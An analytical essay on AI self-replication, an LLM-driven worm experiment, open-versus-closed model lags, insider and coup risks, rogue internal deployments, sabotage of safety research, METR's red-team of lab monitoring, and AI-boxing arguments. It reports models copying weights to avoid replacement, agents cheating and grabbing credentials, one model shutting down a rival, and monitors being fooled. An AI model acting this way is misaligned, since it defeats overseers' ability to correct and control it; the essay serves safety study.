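The worm built by Guan and colleagues had to find computers that could run its language model. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks exploited. The new worm uses its model to work out a separate attack for each machine. It runs the model on infected computers with suitable graphics processors, and infected machines too small to run it send their requests to those computers. The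 worm doesn't use any AI company's service, so no AI company can cut it off.

Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. On average it took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain had seven generations of copies. The worm also used published security notices to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

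A single attack by the worm succeeded about 37% of the time, based on the success rates Jack Clark gives in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*: about 80% for finding the flaw, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for installing the copy. The worm reached more than 37% of the network because other copies tried again where one had failed.

The test conditions mostly favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had active defence software. The model also ran at first on processors outside the network, which the worm was assumed to have hijacked earlier. However, the researchers deliberately did not teach it to hide. The experiment is good evidence that a small open-weight model can reason its way from one vulnerable machine to the next, but poor evidence of how far such a worm would spread where most machines are secure and someone is monitoring them.

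Both experiments fit the pathway in which a person sets the model running. Air and colleagues distinguish the capability to replicate from the propensity to do so, and measured only capability. They cite an earlier study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under pressure when given access to a cluster of machines. In another study, models sometimes tried to copy their weights after learning that they would be replaced. Researchers had created the circumstances in both studies. AISI reviewed models released up to October 2025 and found no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously.

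A model that did spread would differ somewhat from a disease, because the model itself would not evolve. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that copying a file of weights is easy and exact, so natural selection has no variation to act on. The software around the weights can still change. The worm occasionally rewrote its own code to get past a security control, and if later copies kept such changes, the software could adapt to a limited extent.

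Hintze also expects the size of today's models to make secret spreading easy to detect, at least until hardware and algorithms improve. This is convincing for Kimi K3 but less so for Qwen3.6-27B, whose 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office network could transfer them in just over seven minutes.

### How far open models trail closed ones

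These results would matter less if open models were years behind closed ones, but Epoch AI estimates that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, its researchers found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average would have been six months if they had required the open model to score strictly higher than the older model.

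The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. The comparison also omits some of the best closed models because their developers have not released them.

The Institute compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with that of older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

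| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, across many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter criterion |
| AISI, 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers show no clear trend. The Institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by its tests. Epoch's general figure rose slightly from an average of three months for the period to October 2025, and its later figure for hacking is near the top of the Institute's range. The tests differ, and one strong release can change the result.

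A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability when the leading models improve in jumps. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would catch up between August and November, but AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether they would repeat these jumps.

### Why the lag might make release tolerable

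One can accept all of this and still think publication adds little danger. Attackers who use open models have weaker tools than the best closed models, which defenders can use to find and fix flaws first. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of a capability and when malicious people can use it in practice. If defenders use that time well, they will be ready when open models with that capability are released.

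Jan Leike had a related reason not to expect the worst from a model that exfiltrated itself. He thought it probably couldn't build better models, because that takes many processors and world-class skill in machine learning. If it did have the skill, its developer could use the copy it still held to improve its own systems. The escaped model would therefore become outdated and lose influence relative to newer ones. Leike thought it might find a niche, quite possibly a criminal one, that paid its cloud bills. Others might steal it again or misuse it, and it might try to obstruct the regulation of rogue AI. He expected a lot of chaos and harm from this, but not necessarily a catastrophe.

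Economics supports the same conclusion. A model that pays for its own computing power has to bid against companies that run better models and earn more from each processor. Clark reports podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that a processor able to do the work of a human software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. A mediocre model funded by petty fraud could not afford to rent processors at that price.

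Neither argument carries over completely to published weights. Leike had in mind a model cut off from its developer's progress, but an agent that runs on open weights can download the next release. It would then stay a few months behind for as long as companies kept publishing. The new model might have different aims from the old one, which is a problem for a model trying to preserve its goals, but not for a criminal who wants his worm to work better. Rising prices for processors exclude only those who pay them, and Guan and colleagues' worm hijacks the processors it uses.

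### A fixed level of danger

The lag between closed and open models delays the spread of a dangerous ability but doesn't prevent it. As long as developers keep publishing weights and the lag holds steady, open models will reach every level of ability that closed models reach, each about the same number of months later.

The lag of a few months between the leading models and open ones is much more reassuring for ordinary hacking than for biology. Once people have repaired the flaws that a certain model can find, a later open model of the same ability finds fewer. A pathogen, however, doesn't become less deadly because the leading models have improved. Vaccines, screening of DNA orders and better hospitals would help, but a few months is very little time to build them. In biology, an open model could also be far from the best and still be good enough to be dangerous.

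Even in hacking, some defenders can respond much faster than others. The WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, even though a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months. The Firefox result is worse for defenders in one way, because the model wrote its exploits before ordinary users could install the patch.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more hopeful. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July attack, and he argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both are probably right about the organisations they have in mind, since Hugging Face has engineers who can install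 and run a large model during an attack and few hospitals have such staff.

### What attackers gain that they did not have

The usual way to judge a particular release is to ask for its marginal risk, which is the difference it makes to the chance of some harm:

$$\text{marginal risk} = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{release}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}).$$

The second term is often well above zero. Without the release, attackers would still have search engines, ordinary malicious software, older open models and help from other attackers. They could also try to get past the safeguards of a closed model. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, but it also found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. As the safeguards on closed models improve, criminals gain more from an open model that has none.

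The answer also depends on who the attacker is. A state with a skilled hacking service gains little from a model that trails the best by half a year, since it has experts and perhaps models of its own. A competent criminal may gain more. Until now, he has had to choose between tailoring an attack to one victim, which takes expensive expert time, and spreading a fixed attack widely in the hope that some victims are vulnerable. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm like theirs removes this trade-off. Ordinary worms were already very destructive (NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage in 2017). Open weights add the ability to adapt to each victim, using a model that no company can switch off.

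An AISI study in biology comes close to testing marginal risk, though it did not use a published model. People without expertise wrote a laboratory plan for recovering a virus, using either leading AI models or the internet alone. The odds of a workable plan were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Given how far open models usually lag behind the leading ones, they may well offer similar help by now, without the filters. But the study measured only plans on paper, and a beginner with a good plan can still fail in the laboratory.

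A complete estimate would subtract the harm that open models prevent. Besides Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws, according to The Next Web. AISI says that organisations can run open models without sending data to anyone, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. These benefits are larger for a hospital's software supplier than for the hospital, and they help more against hacking than against a pathogen.

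The choice of baseline can also make a series of releases look safer than it is. Suppose ten models are released, and each raises the yearly chance of some disaster by half a percentage point over the one before. Each developer can truthfully claim that its release adds only half a point to the risk from what attackers already have, even though the ten together add five points. If the danger instead begins at a specific level of ability, the first published model to reach that level accounts for nearly all the marginal risk. Its developer has the most reason to hold back, but may not know that the model has reached that level, because better harnesses that come later can make it more capable.

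The test is less conclusive for a model that spreads on its own initiative. Release removes the need to steal the weights and supplies weights that other models can install, but it doesn't make a model try to spread. The marginal risk is small if models rarely try, however easy copying becomes. If many of them do, each new open release puts a more capable model that may try to spread on machines that no developer monitors.

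## When staff and internal agents run a model freely

A developer that keeps its weights secret still lets its own staff and agents use the model, often before anyone outside knows it exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release. The paper also notes that these models, and the staff who use them, often have access to the weights, the training systems and the security controls.

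Someone inside the company might misuse the model, or the model might do harm on its own initiative. Either kind of harm can start on the developer's own machines, without an escape. But the company usually relies on its staff to stop a misbehaving model, and that defence fails if the staff are the ones misusing it.

### Insiders and models without safeguards

Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safety filters, because filters interfere with measuring what a model can do. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos Preview in a trial measuring how much the model helps people write virology laboratory plans. An employee or a spy who can access one of these versions does not have to get past any safeguards.

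The group with this kind of access can be very large. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that relies on the good character of its insiders may therefore be relying on tens of thousands of people it has never met, although these figures are not evidence that any of the contractors wanted a weapon.

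An insider also gains more when the internal model is further ahead of what anyone can buy. If customers get nearly the same model a few weeks later, the insider's main advantage is the missing safeguards. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap to grow, because a company whose model speeds up its own research may not want competitors to have that model. Anthropic already has an internal model, called Model 2, that it does not plan to release.

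A company can guard against an ordinary employee with the methods banks use. It can vet staff, limit who may use which model, keep logs, and require a second person's approval for sensitive actions. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report on these measures to regulators in confidence, since a public account could guide a malicious insider. All of this depends on the people in charge wanting the measures to work.

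### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar drop that assumption in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Forethought published in 2025. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, and that this could happen in an established democracy. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and those others can refuse.
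2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of the people who might refuse.
3. A small group could get control of that AI.
4. Nobody else would notice in time, or be strong enough to stop them.

They describe three ways the third step could happen. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots, for example, pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking until the group was powerful enough to act.

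Some arithmetic shows why the first two steps matter so much. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If it needs only five people, the chance is 77%. (The figures are illustrative, and real conspirators choose people who are unlikely to talk.)

There is reason to doubt that this could happen soon, because a model in a data centre has no troops, and armed forces would have to hand much of their work to machines before soldiers could no longer prevent it by refusing to cooperate. This is a good objection to the military version of the argument, but it is weaker when a head of government already commands the police and wants help with surveillance and propaganda.

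Rivals are another obstacle. Open models trail the leading ones by months, so the conspirators would not have exclusive access to a given ability for long. Whether a few months is enough depends on how fast AI improves. If models start to do most AI research themselves, a lead of a few months could give the conspirators far more capable models than their rivals have. They would also need fewer engineers, who might give them away.

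The plotters also have to get the AI to obey them. If nobody can reliably give a model the aims they want it to have, the plotters can't either, and they might put a misaligned system in power by mistake. Instilling a secret loyalty is harder still, because it has to survive further training and stay hidden from testers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but this is a self-assessment, which is weakest as evidence about a company's own leaders.

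These objections are strong for today's systems but weaken as AI takes over military work and research, so the disagreement is largely about whether and when that will happen.

Confinement doesn't protect against a coup of this kind, and it could help the plotters by keeping everyone else from using the best models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to share their strongest systems with several parties and check them for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Developers worried about theft want to give as few people as possible access to the weights. Sharing a model only partly conflicts with this, because outsiders can use and inspect it without holding a copy.

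At least one company, Anthropic, has accepted part of the argument in writing. Version 3 of its safety policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, which limits how well the policy could protect against a chief executive who was the threat.

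### Why a misaligned model might stay

In the other case, a misaligned model is used inside the company as its developer intended, with wide permissions, and has more to gain by staying than by leaving. This case doesn't require a disloyal human.

A model that escaped would have to hide and find its own hardware, while the developer has thousands of processors running. It would also fall behind the developer's newer models, as Leike expected, whereas a model that stays can help build them. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this figure in a list of complaints about the company, which Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Staff who rely on a model that much have reason to give it more access, and they will interpret most of its unusual actions as attempts to be useful.

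Staying has a serious disadvantage for the model, though, because the developer can retrain, replace or delete it, and any of these could end its aims. A model that expected its next round of training to change it might prefer to leave early, even if its prospects outside were poor. One that thought it could influence its successors would have more reason to wait.

Anthropic's assessments have treated escape as one possibility among several for at least a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out the nine pathways listed in Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage. They include self-exfiltration and a lasting rogue deployment inside the company. Four more involve undermining the company's own research and models: holding back effort on safety research, sabotaging particular safety projects, planting flaws in code to help later misaligned models,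 and corrupting those models' training data. The remaining three involve leaks, other AI developers and governments. Anthropic dropped leaks as a separate pathway in its February 2026 report but kept the other eight.

The August report rates catastrophic harm as less likely from external use than from internal use. This ranking is striking for a company that sells its models to the public, and it fits the idea that a misaligned model's best opportunities are inside the company.

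### An unauthorised copy in the data centre

A model that wanted to act freely inside the company could try to start a copy of itself that nobody monitors. Shlegeris thinks an agent with access to the weights might need only about twenty lines of simple code to do this. He imagines the copy running on ten processors for one hour, which could still be enough for thousands of unrestricted steps in search of a more permanent foothold.

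Much depends on whether agents can access the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but in May it was unclear whether it had introduced one, and Meta was not known to have one. An agent could start a rogue deployment in METR's sense without accessing the weights, by running more agents on the company's existing model servers. It would then depend on those servers and whatever records they keep.

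### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR investigated how close real systems were to this. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and described how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote a public report on all four.

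METR assessed companies instead of single models. This makes sense for internal risk, because the same model can be safe in one company and dangerous in another that monitors it badly. The assessment was not tied to a product launch. METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

On means, METR found that when agents could easily check their own progress, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when they had to be stealthy, judge a strategy or predict what an opponent would do. In one test, Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at telling effective plans for undermining the company's monitoring from ineffective ones. 80,000 Hours also describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in four attempts.

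The evidence on motive came mostly from cheating. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions when a task was very hard, and Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one difficult programming task. Agents that will break rules to finish a task have an ordinary reason to want a rogue deployment, because they usually work within a fixed computing budget and more computing power would help them finish. Anthropic had seen something similar in internal trials, where its report on Opus 4.6, as quoted by NDTV, describes "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" (digital keys that give access to a system).

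METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. So although the agents had a motive to start something small and temporary, there was much less reason to think they wanted to keep it going after the task was over.

To study what opportunities a hostile model would have, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one. Agents there often had the same permissions as the employee who ran them. Rein was able to disable or fool the monitoring software with modest effort, and Anthropic began to repair the weaknesses as he found them. But the monitors can read much of what a model writes while it reasons, and they could not read Rein's private notes. METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had seen those notes, and the most capable models still needed written reasoning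 for hard tasks.

Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a deeply misaligned model within days, or weeks at most, because it would have to take many actions to achieve anything important. Staff could then find and reverse most of what it had done.

METR concluded that agents at the four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Rein thought an agent might get some unwatched computing power, which 80,000 Hours describes as enough to run about one copy of a leading model. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

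METR is frank about the weaknesses of the exercise:

- Any company could leave without public notice before it had approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew.
- Companies could remove or anonymise confidential facts. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to the main question, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

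The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. Still, all three weaknesses make the report more likely to be missing bad news than good news. The finding that agents could start small deployments is therefore more reliable, since the companies had strong reason to dispute it. The finding that agents could not make those deployments robust depends more on METR having seen all the relevant evidence.

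The July attack on Hugging Face partly tested both. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI's agents also got into a cluster of computers inside OpenAI and obtained secret keys and credentials, and that some internal data became visible on the public internet in the process. The episode lasted about two months. Staff had noticed parts of it earlier, but Rein's estimate of a few weeks at most looks optimistic for a company that does not follow up its alarms. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it shut the agents down, as METR would have predicted.

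METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In October and November it published two reviews of Anthropic's latest risk report, but these cover only one of the four companies.

### Sabotage within authorised work

A misaligned model may not need an unauthorised copy of itself if its ordinary work gives it enough influence. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity, describes this possibility in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024). He expects most of the direct danger of a takeover to come from systems cleverer than people, but he thinks the decisive mistake may come earlier, when models of roughly human ability take on the research meant to make their successors safe.

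In his main scenario, a company uses a model to run its experiments, including the ones that test whether that same model is misaligned. A person approves each action. Training has given the model an unintended aim, and it tries to pass that aim on to later models by biasing the safety experiments so that the results look better than they should. The staff find some of the errors but attribute them to carelessness, because the model also makes honest mistakes. They then train and release the next model based on the wrong results.

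Hubinger names four abilities the model would need. It has to make a good plan, and its many copies have to follow that plan consistently, perhaps without being able to communicate. It has to know where it is and when its work concerns its own safety. And it has to judge how much it can do before someone gets suspicious. METR's findings suggest that agents in early 2026 were weakest at this last ability, though many of them were already doing the kind of research Hubinger had in mind.

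The argument from the number of actions is much less reassuring here, because a saboteur can leave nearly all of the suspicious work to a more capable successor. If the company chose the successor's safeguards based on false test results, the successor might cause a catastrophe with all of them in place, without anyone having started a rogue deployment.

How hard this would be depends on what the saboteur has to achieve. Giving a successor a particular aim through its training data seems very difficult, since developers struggle to give models the aims they want. It would be easier to leave in place a fault that training had already produced and keep people from finding it. But the fault might not serve the saboteur's aim, so the saboteur would have less reason to protect it. Researchers on another team, or a model from another company, might also repeat the experiment and get a different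 result.

Hubinger proposes testing for the ability with a war game. In it, a simulated company is about to decide whether to release a badly misaligned model, which runs the safety experiments and advises the decision-makers. One copy of the model writes a plan, and the other copies have to carry it out without further discussion unless they find a way to talk. The model wins if the company releases it or a successor with similar aims, or if its weights get out. Teams of people would play the model's role to check the difficulty, which is about right if most unprepared teams lose and some well-prepared ones win.

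He admits that nobody could build a realistic version soon. He would use the result to decide how a company may use its own model. If a model seemed capable of catastrophic sabotage, the company would have to restrict internal use immediately and could lift the restrictions only after making a positive case that such use was safe.

### Developers' own risk reports

Regulators have begun to ask for something weaker than Hubinger's safety case. Delaney and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must then follow their own plans, but neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans. The European Union's code of practice asks companies that sign it to protect themselves against insiders, explicitly including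 models that sabotage work or copy themselves out.

Anthropic's August 2026 report covers the models the company had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* attributes the change mainly to behaviour in tests that Anthropic designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. In one test, several agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

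Anthropic bases its case for "low" on both its models and its safeguards. It considers the models unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did have such a misalignment, Anthropic says only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance about this worst case therefore comes from the belief that the models aren't misaligned in this way, and much of the evidence for that belief is from tests of their behaviour.

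Those tests may be less reliable than they look. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes its models might recognise tests more often than it believes. A model might also do badly on purpose, perhaps to make its release more likely or to attract less monitoring.

Public use provides a different kind of check, which internal models lack. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. There will be no such evidence about Model 2 if it stays inside the company.

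METR had more information for one of its two reviews of the August report than for the other. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Anthropic shared extensive further data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, Anthropic was closer to the conditions in Hubinger's scenario than it had stated.

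Some critics think the reports leave out important risks. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* points out that misalignment could arise after testing, while agents are at work, and spread from one agent to another. It found that only one of the companies' reports, Anthropic's on Claude Mythos, explicitly discussed this. Calvin complains that a second safety framework, which Anthropic wrote to go alongside its main policy, contains no binding rules on internal use.

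The reports can also reveal facts that outsiders would otherwise never learn. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which Zvi highlights in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company had allowed conditions that a model would have had to work hard to create for itself.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, with access that Anthropic says will be comparable to an employee's. The first evaluator Anthropic chose is Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator who could watch daily work would be better placed to notice sabotage than one who reads a finished report. But the arrangement is voluntary, and a firm that could lose other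 business may hesitate to publish bad news.

### Shutting down the data centre

Shlegeris thinks rogue internal deployments are probably more important than self-exfiltration for a company that wants to reduce the risk from its own agents. Upload limits can make it easy to spot a huge file of weights leaving the company, but an unauthorised internal copy does not have to send anything out. The company still has an advantage against an internal copy because it knows which site to switch off.

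| Route | What the model needs | What is left after the company switches off the site |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration | Access to the weights, a way to send them out, and hardware elsewhere | Any copies outside |
| Unauthorised internal copy | Access to the weights or to the servers that run them, and some spare computing power | Any damage already done, including changes to code or data |
| Sabotage within authorised work | A trusted job in research or training | False results, altered code and any successor trained with them |

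Internal copies are easier to stop than escaped ones, but they can still be the bigger risk. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of starting an internal copy, and the company stops 80% of such copies in time. The chance of a copy that isn't stopped in time is 2%. If the same model has a 1% chance of getting its weights out, and the company can recover from that 10% of the time, the chance of an escape it can't recover from is 0.9%. If the company got better at noticing internal copies and stopped 95% of them in time, the internal risk would fall to 0.5%, below the risk from escape. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate that the benefit of knowing where a copy is running depends on how soon someone checks.

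METR's evidence in early 2026 suggested that the company would win any open contest with its agents. Shlegeris still seems right about where to direct the effort, because the off switch works only after someone has noticed a copy, and he worries about agents that nobody is watching. A company will also hesitate longer to use the switch as more of its customers and its own research depend on the site.

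Switching off the site achieves much less against sabotage. The company would still have to work out which results it could trust, and might have to go back to a model from before the sabotage began, if it could tell when that was. An off switch also wouldn't help against a coup by the company's leaders, because they would decide whether to use it.

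## The argument that little changes because boxing would have failed

Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that no box would hold a superintelligence. On that view, developers who connect their models have given up a barrier that was going to fail anyway. In steps, the argument is:

1. A box that lets nothing out is useless.
2. Any channel rich enough to be useful is rich enough to do harm.
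3. Catastrophe comes from systems strong enough to exploit such a channel.
4. Confinement would therefore not have stopped the systems that matter, and its absence adds little to the risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first two premises directly, and the third fits their focus on superintelligence. They already thought the risk was very high, so they don't offer the conclusion as reassurance.

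### Total isolation

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Bostrom, think a completely isolated AI would be useless. A developer could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them, but then the AI couldn't help cure cancer or invent anything.

The philosopher David Chalmers came to a similar conclusion about his own plan. In a talk summarised in *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he proposed developing advanced AI by simulated evolution inside a virtual world, which he considered the most plausible route and the safest. Nobody would give the systems a "red pill", his term, taken from the film *The Matrix*, for a way out into the real world. A year later he conceded that a perfectly leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the virtual world to learn anything from it, and what they observe affects them.

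Chalmers also wanted to stop information from getting in, because a superintelligence that had read human texts could work out how to influence the people watching it. Today's language models don't meet this condition even before anyone connects them to anything, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it rules out very little. A developer could isolate a new model for a few months while researchers study it. Some information would reach the researchers, and they could learn a lot from it without carrying out any plan the model proposed. Whether such a box is safe depends on what the researchers do with the model's output, which is the subject of the second premise.

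### Alice and the useful channel

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. The developers hope that through her it will produce technology no human could have invented. Alice has to do many things she doesn't fully understand. She might, for example, order unusual materials and assemble a machine from instructions whose purpose she can't check. The AI can then act through her, even though it has no body or internet connection.

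According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people often mistake their argument for a claim that the AI talks Alice into betraying her employer. They think a sufficiently smart AI probably could do that, but their argument doesn't require it. Alice can be completely loyal and follow every instruction exactly as her employer wants, and the harm can still come from the plan itself. Somebody would have to check the plan first, which they compare to examining a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong motive to trick you.

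The example is convincing when people ask for an invention that is beyond them, but less so for other kinds of useful output, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step, so the AI's honesty doesn't matter. People can also limit the possible answers. A laboratory might list 1,000 compounds that its chemists already consider safe to test, and ask the AI which one to try first. The reply carries only about ten bits of information, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. A hostile AI could waste the laboratory's time, and over many replies it could steer the research, but it couldn't pass on the design of a weapon.

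In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom consider an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They find that even an Oracle is hard to make safe, because it can manipulate the person asking, and people may come to depend on its answers, much as in Sotala's third route. They conclude that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

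That is a weaker claim than the second premise. If an Oracle is safer than an unrestricted AI, some useful channels are less dangerous than others, and narrowing the channel reduces the risk even if it can't remove it. However, narrow channels are mostly useless to a company that sells agents. An agent that writes software and answers email can't do its job by choosing from a list of 1,000 safe replies. The premise is therefore too strong for channels in general, but close to right for the ones developers want to sell.

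### Yudkowsky's AI-box games

Yudkowsky tried to test whether an AI could persuade a guard to release it. He played a boxed AI in a private text chat, and another person played the gatekeeper who could let it out. He promised Nathan Russell $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean $20 that July, if they kept the AI in. Both let it out.

He later played three more games, which he describes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had started to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

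After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down suggested rules. The gatekeeper must keep talking for at least two hours but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player decides the results of any test the gatekeeper claims to run, so a gatekeeper can't win by announcing that the AI's cancer cure killed the patients. To win, the AI player must get the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily.

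Neither player may reveal what they said. Yudkowsky insisted on this because he didn't want people to look at a winning argument and say they would have answered it differently. He has disclosed the outcomes and hinted only that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

The games are good evidence that a person who firmly resolves to keep an AI in its box can be talked out of it, since a human did this to three people. But they are weak evidence about real boxes, and Yudkowsky himself calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five games would be compatible with any true success rate from about 15% to 95%. He won both games in which the gatekeeper had nothing to lose, but only one of the three in which the gatekeeper had offered to pay for losing. That might be chance, or people might hold out better when more is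 at stake.

Because of the secrecy, nobody outside the games can tell whether the arguments would have worked on a trained guard, or whether a gatekeeper gave in partly because it was only a game. The rules also forbid the gatekeeper to consult friends or a committee, which a real project would presumably require. But a real superintelligence would be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky and could keep trying for years. He also points out that a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a phone, which the rules exclude.

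The games also don't test the Alice argument, because they test persuasion, which Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't need. Under the rules, a gatekeeper who accepts a complicated blueprint for a molecular factory has not lost, even if a real AI could obviously use it to escape.

### What the undecidability theorem proves

Some readers have taken a mathematical result as proof that no box can work. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, ask whether a single procedure could take any program and any input and always decide correctly whether running the program will harm humans. They prove that no such procedure exists, by showing that it would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Their proof has four steps:

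1. Take any program $T$ with an input $I$.
2. Write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$ and, if $T$ stops, goes on to do something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if $T$ stops.
3. A perfect harm detector, applied to the new program, would therefore tell us whether $T$ stops.
4. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input, so there can be no perfect harm detector.

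Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and take at least one harmful action. Perfectly boxing it would require the impossible detector. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the result, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much broader claim than the theorem supports.

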